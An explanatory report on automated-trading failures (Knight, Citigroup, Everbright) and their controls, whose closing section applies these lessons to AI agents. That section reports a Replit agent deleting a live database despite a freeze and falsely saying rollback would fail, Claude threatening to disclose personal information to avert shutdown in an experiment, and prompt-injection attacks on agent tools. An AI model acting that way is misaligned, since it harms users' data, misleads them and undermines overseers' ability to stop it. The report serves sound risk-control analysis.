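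In 2012, however, the clearing house did not always receive trades in time to stop an error. Some firms combined their trades and reported them late in the day, according to the Industry Working Group. The clearing house had asked the SEC in 2006 to approve a rule requiring almost immediate reporting, and the SEC was still reviewing it six years later. Joseph Mecane, the NYSE executive who signed the group's letter, told the senators that designing the switch had become "very complex". The industry had not yet agreed whether the exchanges or the clearing house should operate it, or which parts should be mandatory.

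### Inside the program, at the firm's edge or at the exchange

A limit can sit in three places along an order's path.

| Place | Information available there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the trading program | The original order and what the program should do with it | The fault that causes the error may also disable the limit |
| At the firm's outer edge | The firm's orders to every venue, and the customer orders behind them | It slows every order and misses any that bypass it |
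| At the exchange | The firm's orders and trades on that exchange | It omits the firm's trading elsewhere and the reasons for its orders |

Power Peg's count of executed shares was a limit inside the program. It suited its task, but a programmer who changed the router could disconnect it without noticing. Some limits still belong inside the program. FIA recommends that the firm running a program set its limit on repeated trades, because the right number depends on the trading strategy. It also recommends that a system refuse any order for a product without a size limit. A missing setting then stops trading instead of leaving it unlimited, as it was at Knight.

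At the outer edge, a separate gateway could compare the router's child orders with the parent orders and add up the firm's positions across all venues. The gateway would not share the router's code, so a mistake in the router would be less likely to disable it.

Firms have a commercial reason to weaken such checks, because each one slows their trading. Chicago Fed researchers interviewed more than 30 people from trading firms, brokers, exchanges, clearing houses and technology suppliers. They found that most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies to trade faster. A check at the exchange removes this incentive because it delays every firm on that exchange equally.

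The trading firm Citadel gave another reason for limits at the exchange, arguing that they are needed as a backstop because nobody can be sure every firm has effective controls (Flanagan, 2013, *Futures Industry Responds To CFTC Concept Release*). But some brokers in the Chicago Fed's study already relied entirely on the exchanges' checks, which did not always stop a mistaken order before it executed. One exchange said it could detect a runaway program that moved prices sharply but not one that built up positions slowly.

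Every exchange in the study had experienced at least one runaway program, as had two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money. At one firm, fixing one runaway program introduced the fault that caused a second.

For a fault like Knight's, the main limit probably belongs in the gateway at the firm's outer edge, because that is the only place where an automatic check could have used both the customers' orders and the firm's total position. A limit at the exchange would still help if the gateway failed, but the firm would have to set it much higher.

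### Independent trade reports

A gateway needs accurate positions, and Knight's own monitor lagged on 1 August. A firm can get a second set of figures from drop copies, the exchanges' duplicate trade reports. An exchange creates each report when a trade executes, as FIA's *Drop Copy Recommendations* (2013) explains. The firm compares the report with the notice its trading system received for the same trade and alerts staff if the two continue to differ. It can also combine reports from several exchanges to calculate its total position.

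FIA recommends keeping the connections, hardware and software for drop copies as separate as possible from those used for trading. If drop copies and trading records pass through the same overloaded system, both may be late or wrong at the same time.

Comparing Knight's trade records with the exchanges' reports might not have revealed the error, because the router's trades were real and Knight recorded them in the 33 Account. If a customer had ordered 1,000 shares and the router had bought 1,400, both sets of records could have shown 1,400 and matched. Knight needed to compare the exchange reports with its customers' orders or with the account's limit. Drop copies would have given it a timely total for either check.

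The value of these reports depends on how quickly they arrive. In 2012, some exchanges sent them within microseconds, while others took hours or waited until the end of the day, according to the Chicago Fed. The futures industry proposed a maximum delay of three minutes for a related type of report, which covers trades that have reached the clearing house, according to Finextra's *FIA makes DMA risk management recommendations*. At Knight's average rate, a firm would add more than $440 million of unwanted positions in three minutes.

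Drop copies also describe trades that have already happened. They can help a firm detect an error sooner, but they speed up the decision to stop trading only if the firm connects them to an automatic limit.

### The dispute over automatic stops

Most speakers at the SEC's roundtable supported kill switches but disagreed about whether a computer should operate them. BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren't a "big red easy button"* (2012) takes its title from Nasdaq's chief information officer, Anna Ewing, who warned that the switches were more complicated than that. Lou Steinberg, the chief technology officer of the broker TD Ameritrade, wanted exchanges in some cases to hold a "human discussion" with a firm about unusual trading. He said an automatic switch that cut off his firm could destabilise the market it was meant to protect.

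Hudson River Trading also wanted exchange staff to make the decision. An automatic system might mistake ordinary trading for an error, or a fault in the exchange's own technology might cut off many firms at once.

Even a brief false alarm can leave a firm with the kind of unwanted position that a kill switch is supposed to prevent. Suppose a market maker buys $10 million of shares and plans to sell index futures to protect itself against a fall in the market. If the switch stops its trading between the two steps, a 2 percent fall in the shares costs it $200,000.

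The danger is greater when the whole market is under stress, because prices move quickly, trading is heavy and many firms approach their limits together. If automatic switches remove several market makers at once, investors have fewer firms to trade with and prices may move further. *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns*, an article published after further trading failures at Goldman Sachs and Nasdaq, reports similar concerns that the switches could backfire.

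David Lauer, the former high-speed trader who had been shocked by Knight's delay, took the opposite view in WatersTechnology's *Should Kill Switches be Fully Automated?*. He argued that people can't monitor such complex systems, so the job needs "computers monitoring computers".

Knight's case supports Lauer. People at the exchange talked with Knight, and the trading continued for another 40 minutes. If Knight lost money at a constant rate, even a five-minute discussion would have cost about $51 million.

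Whether that delay is worthwhile depends on how often alarms are false. Suppose each false alarm costs a firm $1 million in lost business. An automatic stop would still be cheaper than a five-minute discussion unless it produced more than about 50 false alarms for every real one. For a program that loses only $100,000 a minute, the discussion costs $500,000, less than a single false alarm. The case for automation is therefore strongest for programs that can lose money quickly. These sums leave out the harm that a false alarm or a late stop can do to other investors.

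When a speaker called stopping a "commercial" decision for each firm, SEC chair Mary Schapiro replied that it also affected market integrity and confidence in the market. According to SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by a securities industry association, she also asked whether a "blunter but simpler" switch might be best. The speakers agreed that simplicity was important but wanted several thresholds, and time to explain their trading before a switch took effect.

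### Stopping in stages

A firm can limit its losses while people decide whether to stop a runaway system. FIA treats a kill switch as a last resort that people decide to use after other measures have failed. Automatic limits on orders and positions come first, and if they work well at every level, the switch may not be needed.

Suppose a firm can accept the $10 million loss from the earlier example, which corresponds to $145 million of unwanted positions. Its gateway could have two thresholds. At $70 million, the gateway alerts a named member of staff and slows further growth to $15 million a minute. At $145 million, it rejects every order that would increase a position.

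A router running at Knight's average rate would reach the first threshold after 28 seconds. The staff member would then have five minutes to investigate before the gateway blocked further growth. If nobody responded, the firm would lose only about $10 million. A false alarm would slow the firm's trading for a few minutes but would not take it out of the market.

After the second threshold, the firm could still close its positions. FIA's description of a kill switch allows this, since the switch may permit orders that reduce risk while blocking those that increase it. FIA also recommends that limits on message rates never block cancellations. Otherwise, a firm that had sent too many orders could be unable to withdraw them.

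Only a system that has data on the firm's full position can reliably identify which orders reduce risk. Suppose a firm has bought 1,000 shares on one exchange and tries to sell them on another. The second exchange has no record of the purchase, so it would treat the sale as a new short position and might block it. The firm's own gateway could identify the sale as closing the position.

Hedges need separate treatment. A market maker that sells futures to protect its shares increases its futures position, so a rule applied to each product separately would block the sale. The gateway could count the shares and futures together, or it could give the firm a small, fixed allowance for completing hedges. The fixed allowance would limit the damage if the hedging program malfunctioned.

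The firm should not use the faulty program to close the positions, because a router that fails to track its purchases may also fail to track its sales. FIA recommends kill switches that can disable one trading system at a time, and a separate exchange tool for viewing and cancelling orders. With these, Knight could have disabled its router while traders closed the positions through another system.

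FIA also recommends that staff who do not trade manage the position limits where possible. If a broker has used a kill switch on a customer, the customer should not be able to override it.

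## Have automatic limits contained later trading errors?

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Automatic checks stopped about 94 percent of it. Shares worth $1.4 billion still sold before the trader cancelled the rest, almost 14 minutes after selling began. The firm lost $48 million, about a tenth of Knight's loss.

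Two UK regulatory notices describe the error, the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA (Prudential Regulation Authority) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms.

### How $58 million became $444 billion

A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, which would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices. To offset part of that risk, the trader planned to sell a "basket", a group of stocks traded together. The order-entry program let traders enter a basket's size in dollars or in index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, and each unit was worth more than $7,600. The program created orders to sell 349 stocks in 13 countries.

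The trader then checked the basket's value in a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down that morning, so the program used minus one instead of the price. The field showed minus 58 million, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields gave the true total, but the trader did not check them.

The program then displayed 711 warnings in a single window that showed 18 at a time. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which no trader could override, and the rest were soft blocks. The warning about the size of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list and included no figure, because the program lacked the price data to calculate one. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without scrolling down. A final window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

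### What stopped most of the order

| Stage | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | None | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on individual orders | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Orders the trading system could not accept | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion | About $26 billion |
| Cancellation by the trader | $24.6 billion | $1.4 billion, already sold |

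The hard blocks rejected any order for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They let all smaller orders through, although together these were worth more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended. The trading system then rejected seven of these orders, worth $7 billion, because of missing data and markets closed for a public holiday, not because of their size.

The other 284 orders went to an algorithm that spreads its selling over the day, which limited how fast it could sell. In almost 14 minutes, the algorithm sold less than one percent of the $189 billion in orders it had received. Meanwhile, four automatic checks suspended 242 of the orders, most of them apparently for sending too many messages.

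One of the four checks suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 15 percent since the order arrived. Staff had raised this threshold from 5 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since. The check stopped only eight orders, and the FCA concluded that the 5 percent threshold would have stopped more.

The main control missing in London was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have cancelled the entire order, and Citigroup added it there 11 days after the error. A mistaken basket of $3.9 billion would still pass, although it would be 67 times the size of the intended basket and almost three times what Citigroup sold by mistake. The firm also cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250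 million.

### Alerts without a response

The trading system produced 284 alerts about oversized orders within six seconds. That is close to the five seconds that RTS 6 allows for an alert, but nobody acted on the alerts.

The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave. Eight minutes before the error, a desk that usually watched clients' orders had taken over. When European share prices fell, its staff telephoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why, although the alerts were on their own monitoring system. A second team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. It e-mailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later.

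The trader found the mistake at 9:07, about ten minutes into the error, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The screen showed a short position of $800 million, growing quickly, instead of a long position of about $1.1 billion. The trader took another three and a half minutes, until 9:10:30, to decide what to do and cancel the order, which needed several attempts. During the error, Citigroup sold an average of about $100 million of shares a minute, two-thirds of the rate at which Knight's unwanted positions grew.

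Citigroup's alerts appeared on a monitor with staff assigned to it, but they made no more difference than the 97 e-mails Knight's staff had ignored, which were not designed as alerts.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for early settlement. The combined penalty, which the Bank of England put at £61.6 million, was larger than the trading loss. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. Citigroup's own auditors had also reported in August 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks in the program later involved in the error.

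### An earlier Citigroup fault that resembled Knight's

The PRA also described a May 2021 error that was more like Knight's. That January, Citigroup's staff had asked for some checks to be removed from its order router because another system already performed them. Because of a software bug, the change also disabled the router's checks on duplicate orders, volume and price.

Four months later, the router began sending orders for one stock at about 600 a second. The firm's monitoring staff received no warning, because the alerts depended on the disabled check. An exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m. Support staff got approval to cancel the parent order and had cancelled it by 2:45, by which time the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders. Generating that many at 600 a second would take almost half an hour, so the exchange probably noticed after about 12 minutes, and the firm took up to 18 more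 to stop the router.

Knight had similarly disconnected Power Peg's counter in 2005 while changing something else. Citigroup's fault shows why a second check can be worth keeping even when it seems redundant, and why the alarm should not depend on the check that has failed.

### Everbright's two seconds

Everbright Securities, a state-controlled Chinese broker, made a similar error a year after Knight's collapse. On 16 August 2013, its trading program generated 26,082 unintended buy orders in two seconds, according to Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013). The orders were worth 23.4 billion yuan ($3.8 billion), CNNMoney (2013) reported, and 7.27 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) of them were executed. The main Shanghai share index rose almost 6 percent in about two minutes.

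The program traded with Everbright's own money. It bought all the stocks in an index, exchanged them for units of a fund that tracks the index, and sold the units when they were worth slightly more than the stocks. In *光大乌龙指*, a Chinese article on the error, the finance academic Ouyang Liangyi explains that a trader wanted to buy 24 stocks missing from one such purchase and asked a programmer how to use the "re-order" function. When the programmer demonstrated it, a coding mistake caused the program to order 24 complete baskets of the index's stocks, each basket worth about a billion yuan, instead of the 24 missing stocks.

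An Everbright executive gave Caixin a different explanation, saying that the program automatically resent orders if it received no reply within 150 seconds. The Chinese securities regulator's statement, quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*, refers to "program call errors", which fits Ouyang's explanation better. *Error costs Everbright millions* (Chen, 2013) reports that the regulator also blamed insufficient testing and found that Everbright had used the system for fewer than 15 trading days.

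As at Knight, Everbright had set a limit that could not block orders. The department responsible was allowed to trade up to 80 million yuan that day, and the program placed orders for almost 300 times as much. Everbright and its software supplier each said the other should have built the missing check. The department's orders also bypassed the firm's central risk system. Bypassing it saved time in a business where milliseconds matter, but an investigator told Caixin that the system would have stopped the orders.

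According to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16*, the exchange had identified Everbright's account by 11:06 a.m., about a minute after the orders began, and was telephoning Everbright's managers at 11:07. The people it reached were out of the office or knew too little to explain the orders. Meanwhile, Everbright's traders couldn't stop the program normally, so they pulled out the computers' network and power cables. But the program had generated its orders in two seconds, so only an automatic block could have prevented them.

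Less than a third of the orders, by value, were executed. Caixin and Ouyang credit the traders with cancelling the rest. The exchange's account suggests that much of the cancelling was automatic, because Everbright had used a type of order that trades only at the best five prices available and cancels whatever is left. For orders that reached the market, the exchange's account is more convincing because the exchange had the records. Chinese stocks also had a daily price limit of 10 percent, which several of the largest reached.

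The exchange's other checks could not catch the error because each order had a permitted size and price. Officials compared the burst to 100,000 customers each placing an order for 70,000 yuan. Everbright's own orders reached the exchange through the same channels as its customers' orders, and the exchange could not easily tell them apart as they arrived.

### When unwinding became an offence

The Shanghai exchange let all the trades stand. Chinese law protected trades that followed the exchange's rules, and cancelling them would have hurt investors who had sold at the higher prices. Investors in China could not sell shares on the day they bought them, so Everbright exchanged some of its new shares for fund units, sold 1.85 billion yuan of those units, and sold index futures to protect itself against a fall in the price of the rest.

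Everbright did not announce the error until 2:19 p.m., more than three hours after it happened. Until then, other investors were buying on rumours of good news while the firm, which knew the real cause, was selling. The firm's board secretary, who did not know about the error, denied it to journalists.

The regulator fined Everbright 523 million yuan ($85 million) for insider trading, misleading information and poor risk controls, and indefinitely banned it from trading most products with its own money, according to CNNMoney's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013). The fine was 2.7 times the 194 million yuan loss that Everbright estimated on the day, according to China Daily's *Trading mishap reveals flaws in securities sector* (2013). Ouyang calculated that the hedged position might have shown a profit of more than 50 million yuan at that day's closing prices.

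Everbright's hedging reduced its losses, but the firm passed part of the cost to people who did not know about the error. A recovery plan for an error that moves prices therefore needs to have the firm tell the market before it trades out of its position.

| Case | Size of the error | Time to stop | Step that failed | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | $6.65 billion of unwanted positions | About 45 minutes | Deciding | Little; circuit breakers and cancelled trades helped in a few stocks |
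| Everbright, 2013 | $1.2 billion of purchases | About two minutes | Stopping, because the orders left too fast; then undoing | Order type and daily price limits |
| Citigroup, 2021 | 1.07 million orders in one stock | Probably about 30 minutes | Detecting | Manual cancellation after the exchange noticed |
| Citigroup, 2022 | $1.4 billion of sales | Almost 14 minutes | Detecting | Hard blocks, automatic suspensions and slow execution |

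### The FCA's 2025 review

Enforcement cases describe firms whose controls failed. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered a more ordinary group of ten large, medium and small firms that trade with their own money. Officials read each firm's latest RTS 6 self-assessment and supporting documents, requested data, and met the firms to discuss particular areas.

All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many had placed them on an internal server so that an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. Knight had no check at that point. The firms also started new algorithms with small pilot trades in the live market and watched the results closely. Many reviewed an established algorithm as thoroughly as a new one when they moved it to a new market.

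The weaknesses were mostly in testing and responsibility. Some firms tested their algorithms against too narrow a range of market conditions, and some that used other companies' algorithms had a poor grasp of how those companies had developed them. Some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for the pre-trade controls, or their compliance staff understood the controls poorly. Several self-assessments omitted parts of RTS 6. Knight's written description of its controls had similar gaps in the year before its collapse.

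According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the regulator gave all ten firms individual feedback and required two of them to provide attestations, which are formal assurances that a firm will make specific improvements.

The FCA's finding on pre-trade controls is encouraging, but the FCA based it on documents, data and meetings. Before May 2022, a similar review of Citigroup's London desk would have found hard blocks, soft blocks, alerts and two monitoring teams. It would have missed the gap unless a reviewer asked what happened to a basket of many large orders, each just under the limit.

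### Why the cases give no success rate

Errors that a limit stops completely rarely become public. A program rejects the order, the trader corrects it, and no regulator has a reason to publish a report. Officials at the Shanghai exchange said that trading errors, "huge or small, happen every day" and that only the large ones attract attention. Their monitoring system produced more than 100 alerts a day about abnormal trading, and staff referred nearly 1,000 a year for further investigation.

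The number of published failures doesn't show how reliably automatic limits work. If one group of firms makes 1,000 serious errors and its limits stop 999, while another makes ten and its limits stop nine, each group produces one public failure, even though the second group's limits fail at a hundred times the rate of the first's.

Comparing these cases also can't isolate the effect of one rule. RTS 6 applied to Citigroup in 2022 and not to Knight in 2012, and Citigroup lost far less. But Citigroup's trader mistyped an order and sent it to an algorithm designed to sell slowly, while Knight's router kept trading as fast as it could. Citigroup might have lost much more under the same rule if the trader had chosen a faster algorithm.

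Citigroup's New York and London desks offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because they belonged to the same group and only New York had the hard block on whole baskets. But measuring the block's effect would require knowing how many oversized baskets each desk entered and how many the New York block rejected, and the FCA did not publish those numbers.

Firms can gather better evidence by sending deliberately mistaken orders through a test copy of their systems and counting how many get through. The test has to cover each order's whole route to the market. According to the PRA, an independent reviewer appointed after the 2022 error found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time. The PRA wrote that testing the flow of orders across them could have exposed gaps in the controls.

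## How far does the Knight case apply to AI agents?

A trading firm can test an order's whole route to the market because it knows the route in advance, but an AI agent decides many of its steps as it works. An agent is software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. It acts through tools, such as an e-mail account, a database or a broker's ordering system, and usually needs a password or digital key for each one.

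Automated trading is much older than AI agents. Goldstein (2026), in a paper for a European Central Bank forum, identifies the agents' ability to make their own decisions as the feature that distinguishes AI from earlier technology. Knight's router made very few decisions and kept repeating an instruction a customer had already given.

| | Knight's router | AI agent | Lesson that still applies |
|---|---|---|---|
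| Route to the outside world | Orders to trading venues | Many tools, each with its own credential | Put the main limit where actions leave the firm |
| Measure of harm | Dollars | Money, lost data, leaked secrets and more | Set limits in advance, with a separate one for each kind of harm |
| Pattern of the error | One action, repeated | Varied actions that each look reasonable | Limit the running total as well as each action |
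| Instruction to check against | A number of shares | Often a broad goal | Compare the result with the instruction wherever it includes a number |

### One outlet and many tools

Knight's router did harm only by sending orders to buy or sell shares, so a single gateway between the router and the market could have checked every order.

Suppose an office agent has access to a company's e-mail and customer database. It copies the customer records, e-mails them to a stranger and deletes the originals. The e-mail provider handles what looks like an ordinary message with an attachment, and the database receives a permitted command. Each service has only a partial view of what the agent did, just as each exchange had only a partial view of Knight's trading.

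The company could give the credentials to a gateway instead of the agent and route every request through it. The gateway could block a message containing customer records, or stop all the agent's tools at once. This works only if the agent can't send requests by another route. Everbright's trading department had a central risk system, but its orders bypassed it. An agent that can run its own programs on a company computer may find a similar bypass, because that one general permission covers a vast number of actions.

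Limits are easier to apply to payments. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, an article on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton (2025) suggests that financial infrastructure could provide "reversible chokepoints" for monitoring and controlling agents. A bank can refuse an agent's payment without knowing anything about the model behind it. This would limit what an agent can spend, but it would not stop the agent from deleting a file.

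A study of agents that trade options provides some evidence for limits set by the broker. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined two open-source programs that accept orders to sell options without checking whether the customer has protection against a large loss. The same program could therefore lose a limited amount on one brokerage account and an unlimited amount on another, depending on what the account allowed. A broker's restrictions on an account thus protect the customer from any badly designed agent connected to it.

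### Harm without a common unit

Knight could total its positions in 154 stocks because each had a value in dollars. An AI agent's errors often have no common unit. A company can't combine a leaked password, a deleted file, several unwanted e-mails and a wrong medical record into a single total.

Counting actions is a poor way to measure harm. If an agent may make 1,000 database changes an hour, correcting one address uses one change, and deleting the whole customer table may also use only one. An operator can still set separate limits, for example on money spent, records deleted and people contacted.

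An accident in July 2025 shows how little time people may have to stop an AI agent's error. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported in public posts that about nine days into the project, the agent deleted the application's live database, even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent wrote that the deletion had taken seconds.

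The loss relation used for Knight, in which harm grows with the rate of action and the response time, is of little help in analyzing the Replit deletion. The harm came from one step, so even a person watching the screen would probably have responded too late. Only blocking the command, or denying the agent permission to run it, could have prevented the deletion. Lemkin had imposed the freeze by instructing the agent, which left its access in place. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion should never have been possible, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones.

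The agent had also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. Lemkin had no realistic chance to stop the deletion but could undo it afterwards, whereas Knight had 45 minutes to stop its error and could reverse very little of it.

### Varied actions that each look plausible

Knight's error was repetitive, so a simple automatic check could have caught it, such as the limit on repeated executions in the EU's RTS 6. An agent may instead make a series of different mistakes, none of which looks alarming.

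*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Claude ran a small office shop for a month with instructions to stock it, set prices and make a profit. It found suppliers and stocked what employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to people who asked for them, and the shop lost money. A later version did better in Anthropic's offices but lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

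Any shop might offer a discount or sell one item at a loss, so the error would have been hard to catch by checking each sale. A limit on the shop's total loss would have stopped it regardless of the cause. Knight's case supports the same approach, since most of the router's trades also looked normal individually.

Knight could also have caught its error by comparing the shares it bought with the customer's order. This check is harder to apply to an agent, because an instruction such as "make a profit" contains no number to check against. A company can add some numbers, such as a budget and a closing date, but they cover only part of what it wants.

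Unlike the router, agents also read news, messages and web pages, where an attacker can hide instructions, a technique known as prompt injection. In one test cited by Wang and Saxena, attackers who altered the descriptions of the tools that agents use succeeded in up to 72.8 percent of attempts. An attacker who knows the limits can choose actions that stay within them, whereas Power Peg's fault did not adapt.

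The model itself may also work against a control. In another Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude read in a simulated company's e-mails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to disclose personal information from the e-mails unless they cancelled the shutdown. Knight's staff were slow to disconnect the router, but the router did nothing to prevent them. A company needs a way to stop an agent that does not depend on the agent's cooperation or on its reports of what it is doing.

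### The dispute over kill switches and rollbacks

Wang and Saxena want to apply trading safeguards directly to AI agents. They argue that a broker's connection for agents "deserves the same filters" that the US market access rule requires for other orders. They recommend limits on price, order size and frequency, and a policy check in ordinary code that the model cannot rewrite. They reason that an order is small and precise, and that a computer can calculate its worst possible loss regardless of what led the agent to place it.

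Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the traditional emergency tools will be enough. For an automatic kill switch, somebody has to foresee and specify the events that should trigger it, but agents often work in situations that nobody foresaw. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and there may not be one after an irreversible action. They add that close supervision is expensive and removes much of the reason for using an agent.

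Their objection to triggers is weaker for limits on quantities. If Knight's $2 million position limit had been connected to a control that could stop trading, it would have worked even though nobody foresaw that an obsolete function would start on one of eight servers. A spending limit on an agent works the same way. But somebody has to realise in advance that a quantity matters, so the objection remains strong for kinds of harm the company has not thought of.

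The evidence on rollbacks is mixed. Knight's rollback spread the fault to seven more servers and could not have reversed any trades. Lemkin's rollback restored his data because the damage had stayed inside a system that kept earlier copies. An agent that has sent an email or paid a supplier has changed something outside the company's control, so its position is closer to Knight's.

The dispute has legal consequences in the European Union, where the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to let people interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". Gardhouse and colleagues consider this requirement naive for agents, since it assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and that a safe state exists. They also point out that companies using these systems have only a weak duty to implement the provider's oversight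 measures. In June 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### What 26 options-trading systems could lose

Knight's lessons should be easiest to apply in trading, because the harm is in dollars and brokers already have to control orders. Wang and Saxena examined how far the builders of options-trading agents had applied those lessons.

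The researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 765 possible projects, of which 215 used a language model to make, propose or approve decisions about options. Of these, 198 dated from 2026, and 129 had appeared in the two weeks around a single programming competition. The researchers then chose 26 systems for detailed scoring: all eight connections that brokers themselves offered to agents, two academic designs, the seven most popular open-source projects, and nine others that widened the range of designs.

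Each system's code and documents were checked for 18 safeguards. A safeguard received full marks only if something outside the language model enforced it. It received partial marks if it was only an instruction to the model or if the agent could switch it off.

Of the 26 systems, 22 could place orders, and 17 could do so without a mandatory human step. Ten of the 17 had no approval step at all. The other seven had one, but it was off by default or the customer or agent could bypass it. At the broker tastytrade, for example, an agent had to request a test of its order and then submit a code from that test within 60 seconds. The agent could do both itself, so the step might catch a careless mistake but would not involve a person.

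Thirteen systems could reach an unlimited loss, including six of the eight from brokers. This is possible because some options trades combine two contracts, one of which limits the loss on the other.

Suppose an agent sells someone the right to sell it 100 shares at $100 each. It also buys the right to sell 100 shares at $95 each, and has $100 left after paying for this protection. If the shares become worthless, the agent must buy them for $10,000 but can sell them for $9,500, so it loses $400 after counting the $100. If it had received the same $100 without buying the second contract, it would lose $9,900.

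The loss in this example is limited because a share price cannot fall below zero. If the agent instead sells someone the right to buy, at a set price, shares it does not own, the possible loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising. In both trades, leaving out the protective contract does not change the view of where the price is going, so a check for a switch from buying to selling would not catch the omission.

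Only three systems required a person to approve every order in every configuration, and all three were among the 13 that could reach an unlimited loss. Approval limited how often the agent could trade, but not how much one order could lose. An order without its protective contract looks like a routine trade that earns a fee. The approver also does not see the false report or hidden instruction that may have led the agent to propose it.

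Limits on order size had a similar weakness. Ten of the 22 systems that could trade enforced a limit outside the model before sending an order, but four of those ten could still reach an unlimited loss, because limiting the number of contracts does not cap the loss on each one. Only four of the 22 calculated the largest possible loss and enforced a limit on it. A firm trading options has to do this. Knight's figures could suggest that any position limit is enough, because the shares it bought could lose no more than their price.

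Some of the faults closely resembled Knight's. The broker Webull had written code to check the value and quantity of orders, but neither of the two routines that validated options orders used it. Knight likewise had a position limit that could not block anything. In another program, only the written instructions to the model required orders to be confirmed, and the tool that placed orders would act on a single request.

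The two best-protected projects had hardly any users. Each enforced eight safeguards outside the model, while no broker's system enforced more than three. In one of the two, ordinary code first checked each possible trade, and the model could only reject trades the code had approved. An error by that model might make the user miss a good trade, but it could not create a dangerous one.

Wang and Saxena scored the systems from public documents and code at one point in time and did not send them test orders, so a broker may have safeguards that the study missed. One person did the first scoring and the researchers used language models to help with the rest, so another reviewer might have drawn the line between full and partial marks differently. They found no public report of a loss caused by an autonomous options agent. The study shows what the documented designs permit, which Knight's review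 of its controls did not examine for its router.

### The price of waiting for approval

Human approval takes time, and a trade may lose value while it waits. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) reports on a personal trading agent that had run since August 2026 with simulated money at live market prices. Ordinary code watched prices and triggered trades under written rules. Some trades ran automatically within fixed limits, while others waited for approval from the operator, who was also the study's first author.

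The agent noted in its memory that approval took about 20 to 120 minutes for volatile stocks, and that this delay caused trades to miss their intended prices. One rule was meant to sell shares in the chipmaker Micron above $1,050, but the sale went through at $1,038, about 1.1 percent too low. Another was meant to buy below $1,030, but the purchase went through at $1,034, about 0.4 percent too high.

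This evidence is thin, because the range comes from the agent's note, which gives only these two trades as examples, and only 12 orders went through the approval queue during the main study period. But the effect is what one would expect, and it increases risk when the delayed order is meant to limit a loss. If a share is falling and the agent has to wait an hour for permission to sell, the loss grows. AllPath let some such sales proceed without approval, and its limits on order value never blocked the closing of an options position.

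Approval was more useful for changes to the agent's strategy. Each night the agent reviewed its trading and could propose new rules. For the first two and a half weeks the operator had to approve them, and approval took a median of 8.8 hours. He rejected two of the six proposals because he disagreed with the view of the market behind them, though both had passed every automatic check.

For the next five weeks, proposals from the nightly review took effect within about two minutes if they passed the checks, and all 56 did. The agent added 19 rules this way, and the operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Zhang cautions that removing a rule does not prove it was wrong. Still, human review had moved from a few hours before a change to about a week after it. In a live account, the agent could have traded on an unwanted rule throughout that week.

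The system's monitoring also failed in ways similar to Knight's. Four strategies spent days in "draft" status, which left them unmonitored and their automatic loss limits off, while every screen showed them as normal. On another occasion the broker's system replied without an order number, and AllPath recorded trades that never happened. The operator found both problems himself, but human approval is a weaker safeguard when the approval screen shows wrong information.

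### Human approval and market-wide stops

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, considered human approval across the whole financial system in *Agents of change*, a speech to the same European forum in June (Breeden, 2026). She said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic". Knight's trading volume supports her view. One person approving its 4 million executions at a rate of one per second, without a break, would have needed 46 days.

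She said that more sophisticated governance and accountability arrangements might be necessary. She also raised the possibility of guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented this as a question for the Bank's simulation work with other institutions, not as a plan. According to her speech, trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research.

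She was concerned that many agents might respond to the same event in the same way. Knight's collapse offers little guidance on this, because one firm made the error and others could trade against it. If hundreds of firms use similar models and read the same news, a limit that protects each firm may not protect the market.

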